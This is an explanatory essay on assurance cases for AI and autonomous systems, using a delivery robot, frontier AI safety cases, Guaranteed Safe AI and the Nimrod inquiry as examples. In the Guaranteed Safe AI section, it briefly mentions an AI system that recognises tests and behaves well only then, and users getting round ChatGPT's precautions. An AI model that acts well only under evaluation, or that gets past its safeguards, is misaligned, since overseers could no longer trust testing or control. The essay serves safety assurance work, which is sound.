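A proof adds the most confidence when people can check its premises and the failure is too rare or too harmful to test for. The robot's monitor can meet both conditions if it is a short program with a surveyed map. The proof is also available before the robot's first trip, when there are no test results from the site.

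## Giving a formal guarantee its place in an assurance case

The operator's estimate of the robot's risk draws on a theorem, a survey of the bay, brake tests and trips with an observer. An insurer or a regulator will want to know how these fit together. The operator can explain this in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers often call it a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) adopts a common definition that limits each case to "a given application in a given operating environment", so a case for the robot at one site does not cover another.

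### Claims, side-claims and defeaters

An assurance case is structured as a tree. The top is a claim, such as "the robot does not pose an unacceptable danger to people in the loading bay". Sub-claims sit below it, and evidence, such as a test record or a proof, sits at the bottom. At each step, an argument explains why the items below are enough to establish the claim above.

In many assurance cases, the sub-claims only make the main claim likely. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want every step to be deductive, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. This usually means adding a side-claim. For example, "the robot keeps out of the learned zone" implies "the robot keeps out of the bay" only with the side-claim that the learned zone covers the whole bay. Writing the side-claim down lets readers see that it needs its own evidence. If the author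 knows that a step has a gap but not what would fill it, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side-claim that something is missing and leaving it unsupported as a reminder.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step. An undercutting defeater suggests that the evidence is too weak for the claim, for instance because nobody drove the robot near the north end of the bay. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a photograph of the robot in the bay. The team can show that a defeater is mistaken, change the robot or the case to remove it, or record it as an accepted risk. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case justified when people have searched thoroughly for doubts and no remaining doubt would change the conclusion.

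Readers can't easily tell how thorough the search was. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters from published safety cases into types. A team could use these types as a checklist, though user studies have yet to test the taxonomy. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest having another team write a countercase, which needs only one strong defeater to argue successfully that the system is unsafe.

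They also recommend asking whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One way to measure this is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where c is the claim and e is the evidence. Suppose the claim is that the learned zone covers the bay, and the evidence is 1,000 trips without an alarm from a monitor that uses the learned zone. A well-trained robot would produce this record whether or not the zone had a gap, so the two probabilities are equal and the evidence has a weight of zero. Now suppose that a surveyor with a map finds no gap, and that this would happen 95% of the time if there were none and 5% of the time if there were one. The weight is then 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby think that rough judgements such as "low" or "high" are usually enough. A proof of the robot's theorem has a weight of zero for this claim, however carefully people have checked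 it.

### Existing rules on formal evidence

DO-333, the 2011 supplement to the main aircraft software standard, DO-178C, explains when formal analysis may replace reviews or tests. Developers must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, show that their method never reports a property as true when it might be false, and state and justify every assumption behind the analysis. If a proof replaces the tests that would normally exercise the code, they must also show that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them. Some testing on the actual hardware is still required.

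IronFleet's specification would probably have failed the completeness condition, because it let servers carry out one request twice. The rules would suit the robot's monitor, a short program with written requirements, but they fit the learned policy badly because nobody can trace a network's weights back to such requirements.

AMLAS is a University of York method for building a safety argument for a learned component. It has six stages, each of which produces part of the argument: setting the scope, turning the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component, managing data, training, verification and deployment. The method assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, so the wider safety case has to justify them.

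*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. Because the agent has no fixed dataset, the data stage instead produces plans for training, testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers do not see while they build the system.

The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or staying too long in unsafe zones. The verification team ran random trials and also built a simplified model of the vehicle's journeys, using transition probabilities from 5,000 trials. A program called a model checker then calculated how often the model met each requirement. Finally, the team ran trials in which the vehicle started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle.

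| Check | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | At most 20 on a mission | At most 10% |
| Developers' 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verifiers' 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Model checker | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |
| Verifiers' 250 trials near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed every check except the last, and Imrie and colleagues sent it back to the data stage. The model checker's calculation may be exact for the model, but the model came from trials, so the calculation could not reveal a weakness that rarely appeared in them. Imrie and colleagues advise teams to check whether a simplified model still captures the important parts of the system.

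Even the passing results are weaker evidence than they appear. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the teams compared it with an average. With 500 trials, the margin of error on the success rate is about four percentage points, so 60.8% does not establish that the true rate is at least 60%.

The printed formal requirements also swap two of the model's codes, 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal. Read literally, they require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of missions. The results make sense only with the correct codes, so the mistake is probably in the paper and not in the check. Either way, it is a good reason for someone outside the team to read the formulas.

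### A case for the delivery robot

The top claim in the robot's assurance case is that, during deliveries at this site, the robot does not pose an unacceptable danger to people in the loading bay. The argument is that the robot can hurt people there only by entering the bay, and that it enters on at most one trip in 1,000.

This step needs two side-claims. One is that the robot cannot cause harm in the bay while outside it, for example by making a lorry driver swerve. The other is that one entry in 1,000 trips is acceptable. At 200 trips a day, that is an entry every five days, which might be tolerable for a slow, light robot but not for a heavy one.

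The table lists the main sub-claims about entries. A full case would have a row for every premise of the theorem. The cost here counts only the first entry on each trip.

| Sub-claim | Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| In the theorem's model, the policy enters the learned zone on at most 0.1% of trips | With the robot's settings, the bound is vacuous or needs more data than the team collected | An outsider's calculation of the bound from the actual settings and sample count |
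| The learned zone covers the bay | The drivers' routes left a strip unmarked | A survey of the bay, and an observer's record of true entries |
| The robot always brakes at 1 m/s² or better | Rain halves its braking | Brake tests in the wet, and a lower speed limit if it fails them |
| The robot's next state depends only on its current state and action | Hot brakes are weaker, and the state leaves out temperature | Tests of whether recent braking improves predictions |
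| The theorem covers the installed policy | The theorem is about a mixture of policies, and the team installed the last network | A theorem about the last network, or tests of that network |
| The software carries out the policy correctly | A library rounds differently on the robot's processor | A proof about the code, or tests of the exact build on the robot |
| The monitor stops the robot before it enters the bay | The monitor uses the learned zone, so it has the same gap | A monitor with a surveyed map and its own position sensor, tested at full speed |

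The theorem directly supports only the first row. The defeater about the installed policy is the most damaging because it is usually true. If it is true here, checking the proof further will not help, and the team should use about 3,000 observed trips instead of the theorem as evidence about this robot. The theorem can stay in the case as a reason for choosing the algorithm.

### What a guarantee must state

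Before the operator can use a guarantee in a case, its supplier should provide:

- The exact theorem. "Provably safe" is not enough. The operator needs to know, for example, that the theorem limits the average learned cost of a mixture of policies, and with what probability.
- The premises, with the name of whoever checked each one, and how and when they did it. If nobody has checked a premise, the supplier should admit this.
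- The bound as a number, calculated with the settings of the system in use. With only a formula, the operator might not notice that the bound is vacuous.
- The boundary of the proof, meaning which code, build and hardware it covers. The build system should generate this list, to avoid errors like those in libcrux's documentation.
- The conditions that void the guarantee, such as retraining, a new processor, worn brakes or building work on the site, and who must stop the robot when one of them occurs.

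### Confidence in safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, have also begun to consider safety cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to the claim that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The argument is that the model could not significantly help attackers. In other cases, the argument is that controls would prevent a capable model from doing harm, or that people can trust it not to.

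Proofs can do little for claims like these, which depend on what attackers and models will do, but formal methods can help more with the structure of the argument. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) applies logic programming to assurance cases so that a computer can help check how the claims fit together, though people still have to judge whether the evidence is true.

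Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of the cyber case, with seven components that all had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each component, whether they multiplied the confidences or added the doubts. They think this would be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about the future, and harder still for a whole case.

The robot's case also has seven sub-claims. If each has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, and all seven are needed, the result is

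0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

But the case does not need all seven. If the monitor works, it keeps the robot out of the bay even when the policy fails. Both rely on the brakes, so the claim about braking has to be true, along with either the monitor's claim or the other five:

0.95 × (1 − 0.05 × (1 − 0.95⁵)) ≈ 0.94

Most of the remaining doubt is about the brakes, so the team should spend its next week on them. Barrett and colleagues mention that several independent arguments for one claim might improve their result in the same way.

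To estimate the seven figures, Barrett and colleagues propose a variation of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate a probability, see each other's reasoning and revise their estimates. In their version, language models replace the experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they can still be wrong, and models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that people from outside the company look for flaws in the case. They knew of no standard guidelines on how frontier developers should assess confidence, whereas DO-178C specifies how much work aircraft software needs for a given level of risk.

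### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes formal guarantees for AI systems far more capable than a delivery robot. Such a system would have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability, under that model, that it fails to. The world model has to cover every effect that matters to the specification, and should err on the side of caution.

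Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot give enough confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only then. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and engineers later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade as they came to understand the theory. The comparison is a good argument for using models, but a weaker one for guarantees, because bridge engineers also rely on tested materials and wide safety margins, and some bridges still fail.

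Critics mostly object to the world model. One ambition of the programme is to prove that a machine for making DNA will not produce anything dangerous, which would require predicting what a new sequence does in a human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared such demands to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Even with perfect knowledge of biology, people would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Hatfield-Dodds welcomed formally verified software but did not accept it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

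Writing the specification is difficult too. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once, or a range of learned ones. Learned specifications could have gaps like those in the robot's learned zone, and a capable system would have more ways to find them.

Besides a proof of zero risk, Dalrymple and colleagues accept a guarantee that puts an upper bound on the probability of harm, or one that estimates it more reliably with more computation. This answers critics who think their proposal demands certainty, but the bound still holds only if the world model is right.

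Another reply is to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark described what he called a toy example, in which a program extracted an addition algorithm from a network and wrote it in Python, and his team then proved it correct for all numbers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this approach among several worth pursuing, but illustrates its limits with a physicist who could write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one she uses to recognise her mother. The robot's route planner might be possible to write out as code, but its camera system is more like the physicist recognising her mother.

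Researchers are also trying to improve the world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that people can analyse formally, and cites earlier work that measured how far a simplified model departs from the original. This would help the robot's operator measure the mismatch between the model and the yard, but measurements from dry days do not reveal the error on ice. *The Singapore Consensus* says that world models with formal guarantees are still challenging to construct. It also notes that a guarantee can cover just some modules of a system, as with the robot's monitor.

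The main public programme in this area, Safeguarded AI, has changed course. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on the programme, which Dalrymple led at first. Its 2024 plan was to show that frontier AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy, and to build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped a planned machine-learning strand because AI companies would probably develop most of the abilities it needed anyway, and because he expected that none of the applicants would have been successful.

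The agency then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that £18 million has moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

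ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to the critics' arguments. But the new priority also avoids the hardest part of the critics' objection, because a firewall interacts mostly with other software. Hardware still matters even there, as the cache crash in seL4 showed. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to physical systems later, using a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, much like the robot's.

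She also agrees with the critics that trust increasingly rests on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, and that anyone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system they actually have. The dispute is now more about how much of the world people can model well enough for the proofs to matter than about whether AI can produce them, which it increasingly can.

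### Cases written to confirm a conclusion

A safety case can also give people confidence they should not have. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturers had written a safety case for the aircraft shortly before. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review, which reported in 2009.

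*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recalls that the engineers and crews at the aircraft's base had no part in producing the Nimrod safety case, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Its writers had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft: fuel ran close to very hot pipes in a compartment without a fire suppression system.

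Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. They were long and obscure, gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and went unused once finished. He called them "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their authors set out to argue that a system was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe.

A theorem could easily make this worse. Few people at the delivery site could check it, and several pages of mathematics might discourage people there from asking where the zone came from. Diagrams carry a similar risk. Haddon-Cave cites a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, that complex coloured charts of an argument can dazzle both their makers and their readers. Barrett and colleagues nevertheless recommend using pictures to explain confidence to executives. Such pictures should at least show which doubts remain, as Bloomfield and Rushby do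 by drawing unanswered defeaters in red.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", to remind people that their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. He recommended that they be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk. The organisation responsible for the system should write its own case and keep it up to date, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. At the delivery site, this would include the lorry drivers, who know where they reverse and might notice a missing strip of the bay at once. Outside challengers are still useful for finding doubts that the organisation has overlooked or would prefer to ignore.

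British regulators have included these lessons in their guidance. The nuclear regulator, ONR, lists the Nimrod shortcomings in an appendix to its guide for inspectors. The MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on military air safety cases, has a chapter on common pitfalls.

There is little evidence on how well safety cases work, with or without these remedies. Major accidents are rare and have many causes, so it is hard to show that a safety case prevented one. Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases partly because of this lack of evidence. In a review of her paper, Wilkinson agrees that rigorous evidence is lacking, but thinks Leveson gives Nimrod too much weight compared with the benefits that other researchers have described. *Safety Cases* (2020) calls for research on what people need from safety cases, how the cases are supposed to meet those needs, and whether they do.
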